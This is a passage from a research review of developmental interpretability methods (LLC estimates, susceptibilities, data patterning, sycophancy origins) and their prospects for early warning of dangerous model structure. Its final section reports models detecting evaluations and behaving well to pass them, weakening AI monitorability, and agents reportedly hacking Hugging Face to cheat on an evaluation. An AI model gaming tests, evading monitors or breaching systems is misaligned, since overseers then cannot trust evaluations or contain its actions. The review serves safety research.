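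Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the classifier flagged the model before the behavior crossed the 6% threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterward in four. The internal change therefore usually became detectable at the same time as the behavior. Changes built up over about 60 steps with LoRA but leveled off within ten in runs where all the weights could vary. In those runs, the classifier missed over 21% of dangerous checkpoints unless it was recalibrated.

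Features can change without any detectable change in behavior. When Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples, the toxic-persona feature was noticeably more active at 5% bad data, even though their behavior tests found no misalignment at that level. They compared separate models trained on different mixtures, so the result doesn't show that the feature becomes active before misaligned behavior appears within a single training run.

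### Preference training and sycophancy

Many researchers blame preference training for sycophancy, because people often prefer answers that agree with them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three open model families with published checkpoints from each training stage. One of its three tests measures how often a model agrees with the user's stated opinion. A neutral model would score 50%.

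| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Across all three tests and all three families, the models' scores before preference training were at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In Olmo 3, the largest increase in agreement came later, during reinforcement learning on correct answers.

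Yang and colleagues then projected the training data onto a sycophancy direction. In all three families, preferred answers scored higher on average than rejected ones, so preference training does tend somewhat to encourage sycophancy. But supervised fine-tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples, with similar average scores in two of the three families. These scores don't prove which data caused the behavior. Other AI models wrote many of the fine-tuning examples and may have passed on sycophancy from their own preference training.

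Moskvoretskii and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in Olmo 3, where steering toward "evil" or sycophancy became less effective mainly after DPO. But they measured how much adding a persona vector changes the model's answers, while Yang and colleagues measured how sycophantic the answers are without steering. A model can become harder to steer toward sycophancy and still agree with users slightly more often.

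### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning can greatly change a model's behavior while leaving most of its internal features in place. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) used crosscoders to compare a base model with versions trained by either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Most features were about equally strong before and after both kinds of training. The few features specific to one model followed different patterns under supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

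*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) compared the changes inside a model during fine-tuning with the ordinary differences between repeated runs. Supervised fine-tuning changed activations consistently, but the study detected no consistent change from GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO may still have changed the activations in ways too small or too variable to detect.

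The choice of interpretability method also affects what researchers find. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) used a crosscoder that reserves part of its dictionary for each model. The features reserved for the model trained with reinforcement learning formed a distinct group related to tool use. An ordinary crosscoder trained for comparison did not separate them this way.

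Most of these comparisons use only the start and end of a stage, so they can't show when the changes happened. But Wang and colleagues tracked models during reinforcement learning and found that those rewarded for wrong answers became more misaligned over time. Later checkpoints were also less coherent, so the team selected the last one that still gave mostly coherent answers.

Post-training can also move information between layers. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that DPO makes toxic features harder to read in early layers and shifts them to later ones. A researcher who probes only an early layer could therefore conclude that a feature has disappeared when the model still represents it in a later layer.

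## Can training data and schedule be used to choose which structures form?

To choose which structures form, developers would have to intervene before fine-tuning begins. They would also have to get the timing right, because the same change to the data can do lasting damage at one point in training and almost none at another.

### Critical periods

A child with a cataract may never see well through the affected eye if surgery comes too late. Biologists call the window in which such damage becomes permanent a critical period. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for the same effect in an image classifier. They trained it on blurred pictures, then on sharp ones for another 160 epochs (passes through the training set). If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up with one trained only on sharp pictures,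 and its final error was up to three times as high.

Achille and colleagues also blurred the training pictures for 40 epochs, starting at different points in training. The blur did the most harm when it began at around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and little or none when it came late. Turning the pictures upside down or scrambling the labels did no lasting harm. Replacing the pictures with random noise did less harm than blurring them, although blurred pictures contain more information. The researchers suggest that the network learns from blurred pictures that images have no fine detail, but learns nothing about images from noise.

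To see what had changed inside the network, the researchers tracked the trace of the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a network's predictions depend on its weights. It rose during the fast early learning and then fell, and sensitivity to blur followed nearly the same curve. In a normal run, the middle layers ended up with most of this information. After 100 epochs of blur, the top layers held most of it instead, and the middle layers stayed underdeveloped even once the pictures were sharp. These results are correlations. Critical periods also appeared when the learning rate stayed constant, so a falling learning rate can't be the whole cause. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) finds them in much simpler networks and attributes them to the network's depth and the structure of the data.

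### Suppressing syntactic attention

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, tested whether the structure that Saphra had seen form in BERT, a masked language model, caused the model's improvement at grammar. BERT's loss falls steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. As the fall begins, some attention heads suddenly start to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The team calls this syntactic attention structure.

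They added a term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{original}} + \lambda\sum_{i,j}\gamma(x_i,x_j)$$

The sum covers pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ is the strongest attention between the two words in any head. A positive λ discourages syntactic attention, and a negative λ encourages it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. In the grammar test, the model has to pick the correct sentence from a pair, so guessing scores 50%.

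| Syntactic attention | Loss | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppressing the structure throughout training prevented the sudden improvement in grammar, which is good evidence that the improvement depends on the structure. The penalty may also have blocked other useful attention between the same words, so some of the damage may have come from that rather than from lost grammar. Encouraging the structure throughout training didn't help with grammar and made the model much worse overall.

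Briefly suppressing syntactic attention made it appear sooner and more strongly. Chen and colleagues attribute this to competition between strategies. Under suppression, the model turned to another strategy at about step 6,000, which they think syntactic attention normally crowds out. The benefit of brief suppression was small and no longer significant after longer training. They also chose the duration, 3,000 steps, because it gave the lowest loss of those they tried.

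Bad timing had a larger effect. The models did worst when the team removed the penalty around step 6,000, during the switch to the other strategy. If the team removed it earlier, syntactic attention recovered. Later removal did only limited damage to overall quality, but syntactic attention never rose sharply. Developers who change the training setup partway through a run therefore have a practical reason to check whether a transition is under way.

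### From a target to data weights

Chen and colleagues could suppress syntactic attention because a program could measure it in every sentence and penalize it. Patterning changes only the training data. It starts from the response matrix χ, whose entries are susceptibilities. To a first approximation, a small change dh in the data shifts the observables by dμ = χ dh. Wang and Murfet choose the shift they want and solve for the data:

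$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\text{target}}$$

Here χ† is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse. A dataset usually has far more examples than there are observables, so many different changes would produce the same shift. The pseudo-inverse gives the change with the smallest sum of squares. If no change can reach the target, it gives one that comes as close as possible.

Each mode in the matrix's singular value decomposition links a data pattern v to a pattern u in the observables with coupling strength σ, so

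$$dh=\sum_k \frac{1}{\sigma_k}\,\langle u_k, d\mu_{\text{target}}\rangle\,v_k$$

Suppose a mode for copying names has a coupling of 2 and a mode for matching brackets has a coupling of 0.1. To increase each by 1, the data must change by 1/2 = 0.5 along the first mode's pattern and by 1/0.1 = 10 along the second's. If both patterns started with a weight of 1, their new weights would be 1.5 and 11. Reducing bracket matching by 1 instead would require a weight of −9, which ordinary training can't use. Linear extrapolation is also unreliable for a change as large as 10.

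Weak couplings also magnify measurement errors. If researchers measured the second coupling as 0.05 instead of 0.1, they would change the data by 20 and get twice the intended response. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues note that even a good estimate of χ can have a poor pseudo-inverse. A standard remedy, ridge regularization, replaces 1/σ with σ/(σ² + r) for a small r. With r = 0.01, the first data change stays at about 0.5 and the second falls from 10 to 5. This makes the data change less extreme, but the bracket mode moves only half as far as intended. Wang and colleagues used the plain pseudo-inverse in their experiments and did not test whether ridge regularization would change the results.

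### Speeding up or blocking the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet first applied patterning to the two-layer language model with 3 million weights. Baker and colleagues had already found a mode in this model that links repeated pairs of tokens to the induction circuit. When the target is a single mode, the formula reduces to reweighting tokens according to how strongly they belong to that mode's data pattern.

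The researchers measured susceptibilities on enough text for about 4,000 training steps, then trained new models for up to about 20,000 steps by repeating that text. They multiplied the loss on the tokens most strongly linked to repetition by 0, 1 (the control), 2 or 4, with four seeds at each setting.

With a factor of 0, almost no induction heads formed. With a factor of 2 or 4, they formed earlier and had higher prefix-matching scores. The controls typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while models with a factor of 4 often had three. As a side effect, blocking the circuit changed how the heads responded to word endings, numbers and opening brackets. In the runs Wang and Murfet compared, the control had the lowest loss on the original data.

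The scores for induction heads come from attention patterns and don't rely on susceptibilities, so this is good evidence that a known mechanism changed. It is weaker evidence that calculating the susceptibilities was necessary. Induction heads help predict repetitions, so few should form if the model gets no training signal from repetitions. A stronger control would pick out repeated pairs with a simple rule and give them the same weights. It would also need far less computing, since measuring the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much as training the model.

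Simple changes can work. In two further experiments, Wang and Murfet edited the text by hand. Shortening every run of spaces broke up the "spacing fin", the group of spacing tokens that had appeared in plots of this model. Adding long runs of closing curly brackets produced a new fin made of brackets.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced induction heads back to the training samples that influenced them most and found that highly repetitive text, mainly LaTeX and XML, made the heads form faster. These samples mostly affected how fast the heads formed, and the heads did not depend on any small set of them. This is compatible with the blocked circuit in the 3-million-weight model, where the factor of 0 removed strong repetitions throughout the data. The study also generated artificial text from patterns in the influential samples. Text based on the samples that influenced its smallest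 model also made induction heads form faster in models of other sizes.

Wang and Murfet applied their data weights from the first step of training. They hope eventually to adjust the data as structures emerge, and suggest that small adjustments during short, critical periods might be enough. Lee and colleagues found that extra repetition helps most as the circuit starts to form, which supports this idea, but the BERT experiment suggests that a badly timed change can do harm.

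### Choosing between two bracket rules

A harder test is to choose between two algorithms that fit the training data equally well. Wang and Murfet used small transformers that read up to 40 round brackets and decide whether they are correctly nested. The training set leaves out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A model can get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by only counting the opening and closing brackets. On the missing sequences, a model that checks nesting scores 100% and one that only counts scores 0%.

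Since the posterior favors the lower LLC when losses are equal, the aim was to find examples that would raise the LLC of one rule more than that of the other. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities on 1,024 sequences and compared three models that mostly checked nesting with three that mostly counted. Two kinds of sequence stood out:

- "almost nested" sequences, which are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, and which should make the nesting rule more complex;
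- "almost equal" sequences, in which the two counts differ by two and closing brackets tend to run ahead of opening ones, and which should make the counting rule more complex.

They generated more sequences of each kind, used them to replace other incorrect sequences in the training set, and trained 100 new models on each version of the data.

| Training data | Average accuracy on the missing sequences |
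|---|---|
| Original (control) | 31.0% |
| With more "almost nested" sequences | 0.4% |
| With more "almost equal" sequences | 49.7% |

When trained on more "almost nested" sequences, all 100 models learned to count. The other averages don't translate directly into proportions, because some models fall between the two rules. If every model followed one rule perfectly, about 31 of the control models and 50 of the "almost equal" models would check nesting.

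Both shifts went in the predicted direction, but the evidence supported the explanation in only one case. Wang and Murfet estimated the LLCs of 15 existing models on the new data. As intended, "almost nested" sequences raised the LLC of models that checked nesting and hardly affected the others. "Almost equal" sequences lowered the LLC of every model, most of all those that checked nesting, although they were meant to raise the LLC of the counting models. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data was too large for the linear approximation.

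There may also be an explanation that doesn't involve the LLC. An "almost nested" sequence goes wrong only in its last two brackets, so training on it strongly pushes a model to get the final count right. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by adding other sequences that are just as rare but have no large effect on either LLC. The experiment also steered models more reliably toward the rule that fails on new sequences than toward the one that works.

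### Debiasing a reward model

A reward model scores answers so that developers can train an assistant to produce better ones. Reward models often give higher scores to long or heavily formatted answers, partly because people's preferences in the training data tend to favor such answers. For *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 pairs of better and worse answers, then tried to reduce this bias by reweighting the pairs and retraining.

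They defined the bias with a benchmark called RM-Bench, which contains each answer in a short version, a detailed version and a detailed version with formatting. On "Easy" comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, on "Hard" ones the wrong answer does, and on "Normal" ones the styles match. The observables were the losses on the three groups. The target was (2, −1, −2), meaning a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Normal and Hard. A second version used fifteen observables, one for each difficulty level in each of five subject categories.

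| Accuracy, average of five seeds | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Three observables | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen observables | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With three observables, accuracy rose 14.2 points on Hard but fell 14.0 points on Easy, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The fall on Easy was intended, because a model that ignored style but judged content no better than before would presumably score about 70% on all three groups. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17, a large reduction in bias, but the Normal score shows no improvement in judging content. The gains on Hard were also uneven, at 36 points on chat questions and 0.3 on code.

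About 5% of the pairs received negative weights in this version and 18% in the fifteen-observable one. Wang and colleagues swapped the better and worse answers in these pairs, which they describe as a heuristic. They also calculated that the predicted shifts in loss were about as large as the losses themselves, far outside the range where the linear theory holds. They therefore used the formula to guide the direction of the change and chose the strength of the change by trial.

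### Tracing a side effect

The three-observable version did much worse in one category, harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Its accuracy on the Easy comparisons in that category fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The correct response answers the question and the wrong one is often a brief refusal, so a model that has learned to penalize length may choose the refusal.

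Wang and colleagues looked for training pairs of the same kind and found 2,112 in which the worse answer was a refusal and the better one was more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs, and more than a quarter had negative weights. When the team set these weights back to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, while the gain on Hard stayed at 14.6. This is convincing evidence that the weights on these pairs caused most of the drop. Changing data also has a practical advantage, because researchers can inspect which examples an intervention affects. The fifteen-observable version had a drop of only 1.7 points, but it lost more accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark.

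### Comparison with other ways to remove the bias

SteerRM, the closest published method, uses sparse autoencoders to find a reward model's formatting features, then suppresses them. Its best gain on Hard was 10.3 points in its main setup, and 13.2 when its developers used examples from RM-Bench to find the features. These results come from different reward models, so they aren't directly comparable with those of Wang and colleagues. With the 10.3-point gain, SteerRM lost only 5.5 points on Easy and gained 1.6 overall. It also needs no retraining, whereas Wang and colleagues used about 2,000 GPU-hours to compute susceptibilities alone.

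That effort is easier to justify if the results transfer to other models. The three-observable data weights from the 9-billion-parameter model raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 in Gemma 2 27B. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was only 2.8 points, compared with 9.2 for SteerRM on a reward model based on the same network.

A rule based on length alone might have much of the same effect. Of the surface features that Wang and colleagues examined, the difference in word count correlated most strongly with the data weights, at −0.23. Among pairs of similar length, formatting was almost unrelated to the weights, although the benchmark varies both length and formatting. When the team reweighted pairs by length alone, Hard accuracy rose by 30.0 points, but Easy accuracy fell by 41.3 and RewardBench 2 by 9.4. In a matching run, patterning raised Hard accuracy by 12.2 points and lowered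 Easy accuracy by 13.6 and RewardBench 2 by 1.5.

This length rule was much more extreme than patterning. If the better answer's lead in word count is one standard deviation above average, the general trend in patterning's weights would give the pair a weight of about 0.84. The length rule gave it about −1.5, which reverses the preference. If the length rule's effects scaled down in proportion, a version that gained 12.2 points on Hard would lower scores by about 17 points on Easy and 4 on RewardBench 2, slightly worse than patterning. But milder reweighting may do proportionally less harm. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a length rule of another strength might give a better tradeoff, but they did not test a range of strengths.

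The choice of benchmarks also favors patterning. The team used RM-Bench for both the target and the main test, and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings, so neither benchmark was a fully independent check.

### A changed score or a changed mechanism?

The induction experiment changed attention heads that researchers could identify and score. In the bracket experiment, Wang and Murfet inferred the rule from a model's answers, which is reasonable when only two rules are likely. The reward-model experiment had no comparable list of possible mechanisms. Its observables were benchmark losses, so the target covered how well the model should do on each group of questions, but not how it should compute its scores.

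The same data weights worked in Gemma models of three sizes, which have different components. This makes it harder to argue that patterning acted on a particular mechanism. The weights may mainly identify training pairs that reward style, a property of the data that any similar model would learn.

Researchers could test whether patterning changed the mechanism by finding features for length and formatting in the original reward model and suppressing them before and after patterning. If suppression changed the scores much less after patterning, the model would have come to rely less on those features. If suppression changed the scores just as much, the model would still be using the features, and patterning would have offset their effect elsewhere in the network.

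## Do the methods work on large language models?

Researchers have run these methods on models with up to 9 billion parameters, the size of the reward model in the patterning experiment, but most of the detailed results come from transformers with a few million. Larger models are harder to study because sampling takes a lot of compute, samplers may be unreliable with billions of weights, researchers understand few mechanisms well enough to check the results against them, and most developers do not release checkpoints.

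### The cost of sampling

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated the LLC of Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For the largest model, they ran four chains of 100 steps each, using 32 passages of 2,048 tokens at each step. One estimate took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a high-end GPU, and processed as much text as 12.5 steps of the model's original training.

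Pythia-6.9B has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and an MLP, or 1,056 components. If an estimate for one component takes as long as one for the whole model, the costs are:

| What researchers measure | Estimates | GPU-hours | Equivalent training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model, one checkpoint | 1 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Whole model, 154 checkpoints | 154 | 539 | 1,925 |
| Every component, 154 checkpoints | 162,624 | 569,184 | 2.03 million |

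Following the whole model takes about 1.3% as much text as training did. Following every component would take 14 times as much text as training and would occupy one GPU for 65 years. Researchers can avoid some of this computation by reusing the output of the layers before the component, since that output doesn't change. They can also make fewer estimates. One per layer at 20 checkpoints would take 2,240 GPU-hours, close to the 2,000 that the reward-model study used for susceptibilities.

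Studying a narrow task also reduces the computation needed. Ji and colleagues tested only bracket matching, in strings of 128 tokens. Each of their SGLD estimates for a single component used about 330,000 tokens, an eightieth of the amount used for Pythia-6.9B. This let them cover all 144 components of Pythia-1B at all 154 checkpoints, but their results apply only to bracket matching.

### Samplers with billions of weights

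The benchmark by Hitchcock and Hoogland only covers networks with up to about 100 million weights, and Pythia-6.9B is about 69 times larger. Hitchcock and Hoogland also cite a proof which implies that a basic form of Langevin sampling diverges on deep linear networks with more than one layer. The proof concerns sampling from the whole space of weights, so sampling close to a checkpoint may still work.

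Larger models also need smaller steps. Urdshals and colleagues used a step size of 0.001 for the 14-million-parameter model and 0.000003, with half as many steps per chain, for the largest. This could make the estimates too low. The estimates were in the hundreds even for models with billions of weights, and the team lists these unrealistic values among the method's serious problems. It therefore compared checkpoints of the same model, measured with the same settings, rather than models of different sizes.

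### Compressibility as an outside check

Since nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer, Urdshals and colleagues compared their estimates with how far they could compress each model. If many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, a coarse description of the weights should be enough. For a model with d weights and a permitted rise in loss of ε, their argument gives the number of bits needed per weight as roughly

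$$b \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

Their main test was quantization, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values. They looked for the smallest number of values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5 nats at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. They left out later checkpoints because the original training runs seemed unstable.

| Compression method | Relation to the LLC estimate |
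|---|---|
| Quantization, with the range chosen to minimize the loss | Close to linear over much of training (R² of at least 0.98) |
| Quantization, with the range set by the largest weight | Same direction, but a poorer linear fit |
| Factorization (replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones) | Mostly as expected, but flat late in training for Pythia-6.9B |
| Random noise in proportion to each weight | Mostly as expected |
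| Equal random noise on all weights | No simple relation |
| Removing random attention heads, then retraining | Results too uneven to compare |

Models with higher LLC estimates were generally harder to compress. But the linear fits leave out some checkpoints, and both the LLC and the difficulty of compression rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting compressibility against the training step instead of the LLC gives similar curves. A stronger test would compare checkpoints at the same point in training, for example from runs with different seeds, to see whether the LLC predicts their compressibility.

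The formula and the experiment also agree only on the trend. With an LLC of 500 and 6.9 billion weights, the formula gives less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight, while even a grid with two values needs one bit per weight. The formula assumes a very small ε, so it may not apply at 0.5 nats. Either way, the experiment can't confirm the size of the estimates.

### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

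To test whether the geometry of the loss reveals how a model works, researchers need a mechanism identified by other means. Ji and colleagues identified one for bracket matching, using interventions alone. They gave Pythia-1B strings of nested brackets of two or four types and looked for signs of a stack, a running list of the brackets still open.

The researchers ablated all 144 components, then restored them one at a time until the model recovered 80% of its preference for the correct closing bracket over an incorrect one. Using probes and further interventions, they assigned roles to 26 components. The earliest encode the current bracket, the next group updates the stack, later heads retrieve the type of bracket to close, and the last layers shape the prediction. Removing the directions that encode the stack lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random directions left it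 between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is strong evidence that the model uses a stack, although the variables the researchers named account for only 76% of the model's preference for the correct bracket.

The circuit changed during training. One attention head helped with two-type brackets at step 1,000, but by step 32,000 the model did better without it. The search for a sufficient set of components found one with 24 at step 1,000 and one with 13 at the end. The 26 components are therefore an imperfect guide to earlier checkpoints.

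### Changes in curvature and in causal effect

Ji and colleagues then compared each component's causal effect, measured by ablation, with its Fisher trace, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to small changes in the component's weights. A component that contributes more to the model's predictions should score higher on both.

Changes in the two quantities between neighboring checkpoints had a median partial rank correlation of 0.51. This correlation compares the changes by rank, after controlling for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. It was positive for 97% of components.

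Most of the match between Fisher trace and causal effect came from a trend shared across the model. When the team replaced each component's causal effect with the median effect of all the components, the correlation was 0.50, almost the same as before. When they used the effect of another component chosen at random, it was 0.26. A rising Fisher trace is therefore better evidence that components in general are gaining influence than of which ones are.

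A component's Fisher trace can also change when other parts of the network change. The team combined weights from different checkpoints and attributed 44% of the changes to later parts of the network, 35% to earlier layers and 21% to the component's own weights. Refined LLCs may have the same problem, since they also depend on the weights that researchers hold fixed.

Redundancy also hid the importance of some heads. At step 32,000, ablating the eight first-layer heads together lowered the model's preference for the right bracket by 2.80, but the effects of ablating them one at a time added up to only 0.08. Changes in the heads' combined Fisher trace followed changes in the individual effects but not in the joint effect. Geometric measurements of one component at a time can therefore miss a redundant group, as can ablating one component at a time.

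### How far the samples moved

The study's first warning is that standard SGLD moves the weights too far, a problem that also affects susceptibilities. Ji and colleagues defined a region around each checkpoint where predictions stay nearly the same, meaning that loss changes by at most 0.1 nats and accuracy by at most two percentage points. They then ran SGLD with a widely used library's standard settings on five components and the whole model at four checkpoints. None of the 48 chains stayed inside the region.

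The cause is accumulated noise. With a step size of 0.00001, noise moves each weight by about √(160 × 0.00001) = 0.04 over 160 steps, which was typically three times the size of the weights. With a step size ten times larger, the movement was seven times their size. At the smaller step size, the chains also drifted toward weights that fit the small set of test strings better than the checkpoint did, so the LLC estimate was negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases, although a true LLC can't be negative.

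A chain stayed inside the region only when the localization strength was about 700,000, compared with the standard 100. At that strength, the data had almost no influence on the samples.

Such estimates can still produce smooth curves over training. In a separate sweep with weaker localization, sampling raised the final model's loss on closing brackets from 1.4 to 10.6 nats, about as bad as guessing uniformly among all tokens. The loss after sampling was similar at many checkpoints, so the whole-model estimate rose mainly because the checkpoint's own loss fell. The correlation between the estimate and that loss was about −0.99. A rising LLC is therefore weak evidence of growing complexity unless researchers check that the sampled models still behave like the checkpoint.

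Ji and colleagues used plain SGLD, but the adaptive versions that did best in the benchmark might stay closer. Urdshals and colleagues used an adaptive version, so this result does not show that their estimates are wrong. The result still provides a simple test that any such estimate should pass.

### From artificial brackets to natural text

For their main measurements, Ji and colleagues replaced SGLD with random changes to the weights, small enough to stay inside the region. At the final checkpoint, they also used a slower sampler that can reject a proposed move. They measured loss as the difference from the checkpoint's own predictions, which makes every checkpoint an exact minimum. On artificial brackets, the resulting LLC estimates ranked the 144 components similarly to ablation, with a correlation of 0.64.

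The second warning is that this correlation fell to 0.16 for brackets in natural text. Among attention heads alone, it was −0.18. The model handled brackets more accurately in natural text (83.6%) than in the artificial strings (60.1%), so a missing skill does not explain the weak correlation. But the natural text contained only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings, and the team had not identified the circuit on natural text.

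The result also depends on how researchers measure distance between weights. The team got the correlations of 0.64 and 0.16 by changing weights in proportion to the typical size of the weights in each matrix. When they used changes of the same absolute size everywhere, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.56. In theory the LLC doesn't depend on this choice, but the estimates do. A researcher without a known circuit would have no obvious way to tell which ranking to trust.

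### Does the LLC add anything to ordinary curvature?

In this experiment it added very little. The LLC estimates ranked components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did, with a correlation of 0.997. The reason is that localization makes an estimate depend on curvature, as in the earlier formula for a single weight. For many weights and an exactly quadratic loss, the estimate is a sum over directions:

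$$\hat\lambda=\frac12\sum_i\frac{s\mu_i}{1+s\mu_i}$$

Here μ is the curvature in each direction, and s combines the inverse temperature with the distance the weights may move. A direction's contribution is proportional to its curvature when sμ is small and nearly 1/2 when sμ is large. The team sampled with s = 10, which made sμ small for nearly all directions, so the estimate was roughly proportional to the Fisher trace.

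At larger s, the formula counts constrained directions, which is closer to what the LLC means. Ji and colleagues calculated this count from the curvatures, without sampling. It grew about fourfold with each tenfold increase in s and never leveled off, so no single value stood out as the LLC. Changes in the count were more specific to each component than changes in the Fisher trace, but they followed causal effects much better in the 118 components outside the circuit (0.47) than in the 26 inside it (0.09). The team attributes this difference to circuit components gaining influence along directions that are already constrained, which raises the curvature but not the count. A monitor based on the count could therefore miss an existing circuit becoming stronger.

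The LLC should differ from curvature when the loss isn't quadratic. Inside the region, the correction for this was typically 0.03% of the estimate at s = 10,000. Larger movements gave larger corrections, but they also took the MLPs out of the region. Measurements on pairs of components did contain some information beyond the Fisher matrix, but the signal was weak. Their correlation with the pairs' joint effects was about 0.15, compared with 0.05 for control pairs.

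These results cover one model and one artificial task. In the small network that learned addition, the LLC kept falling after the network generalized while the Hessian trace rose, so the two measures can differ. Still, the Fisher trace is a sensible first measurement for a large model, and researchers should show what an LLC estimate adds to it.

### Access to checkpoints

Public checkpoints already allow larger tests than anyone has reported here. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model has public checkpoints from every stage of training. If compute time grows in proportion to model size, one LLC estimate for this model would take about 16 GPU-hours. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, are harder to study because their developers don't publish the checkpoints.

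Resolution expects that access may also become harder because some of the best models may not be widely available for long periods after development, and companies may be unwilling or unable to share them with outside groups that lack strong security. This is one of its reasons for building a large organization, which can spread the cost of security over many projects. Resolution discusses this access mainly as a way to use frontier models for research, but developmental work on those models would also require their weights from many points in training.

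The founders stayed outside the AI companies partly so they could speak out if they found only obstacles to alignment, and partly because they think safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches. They still expect to collaborate with the companies on some projects.

Resolution's founders think coding agents have made automated experiments feasible since late 2025, but that models still lack the best researchers' judgment about which experiments to run. They plan to combine theory and experiments to catch false progress, and they are not confident that automation will work in time. Few mechanisms are known, and automation could help researchers find more, since finding a circuit takes many interventions. Ji and colleagues already used AI tools to write software and manage their experiments. But automation can't replace missing checkpoints, so a developmental study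 of a frontier model needs a company that will either share its checkpoints or run the study itself.

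## Could these methods give early warning of dangerous structure?

An AI company would have a strong reason to share or study its checkpoints if they could warn it that a model was becoming dangerous. The program's founders hoped in 2023 that developers could then intervene in the training run or stop it. For this to work, four things must be true:

1. Dangerous behavior depends on some structure inside the network.
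2. The structure forms through changes that researchers can detect.
3. Researchers can detect those changes before the behavior does harm.
4. They can then work out what has formed and act on it.

If each of these had an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones were, the whole argument would have only a 41% chance.

### Why behavioral tests may not be enough

Developers mostly look for danger by testing how a model behaves, which works less well once the model can recognize a test. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. Google DeepMind's interpretability team writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the model had become much better at noticing tests and behaved well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed this awareness by subtracting a direction from the model's activations,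 the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%.

Newer models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that suspects a test may still behave as it would elsewhere, but its good behavior is weaker evidence of how it behaves outside tests. Developers also use AI monitors to read agents' actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

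Measuring a network's structure doesn't require the model to misbehave during a test, so it could be useful even if it gave no earlier warning than the behavior. But researchers estimate LLCs and susceptibilities on particular text, so they could miss a structure that matters only in situations that text doesn't cover.

### Is there a distinct structure to find?

The first premise is trivially true because everything a network does depends on its weights. But a useful monitor must detect a structure that accompanies the danger and is absent from harmless models of similar ability. The toxic-persona feature in GPT-4o comes close, since strengthening it caused harmful answers. Some dangerous knowledge also seems separable. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological hazards from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters.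 The models did not acquire the targeted knowledge, and it was hard to teach them later through fine-tuning.

Other dangers may have no separate structure. A model might need only a small change in its aims to do harm with ordinary abilities such as planning, persuasion and programming. Fine-tuning can produce such a change by strengthening directions that have existed since early pretraining.

Some of the danger may also come from how agents interact. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. Studying one network might reveal the skills the agents used, but probably not what hundreds of them would do together.

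### Sudden changes and gradual ones

A commenter on the 2023 agenda argued that safety researchers most need to detect sudden changes, because people have time to notice a slow change and work out where it is heading. Several known structures formed quickly, including induction heads and syntactic attention in BERT.

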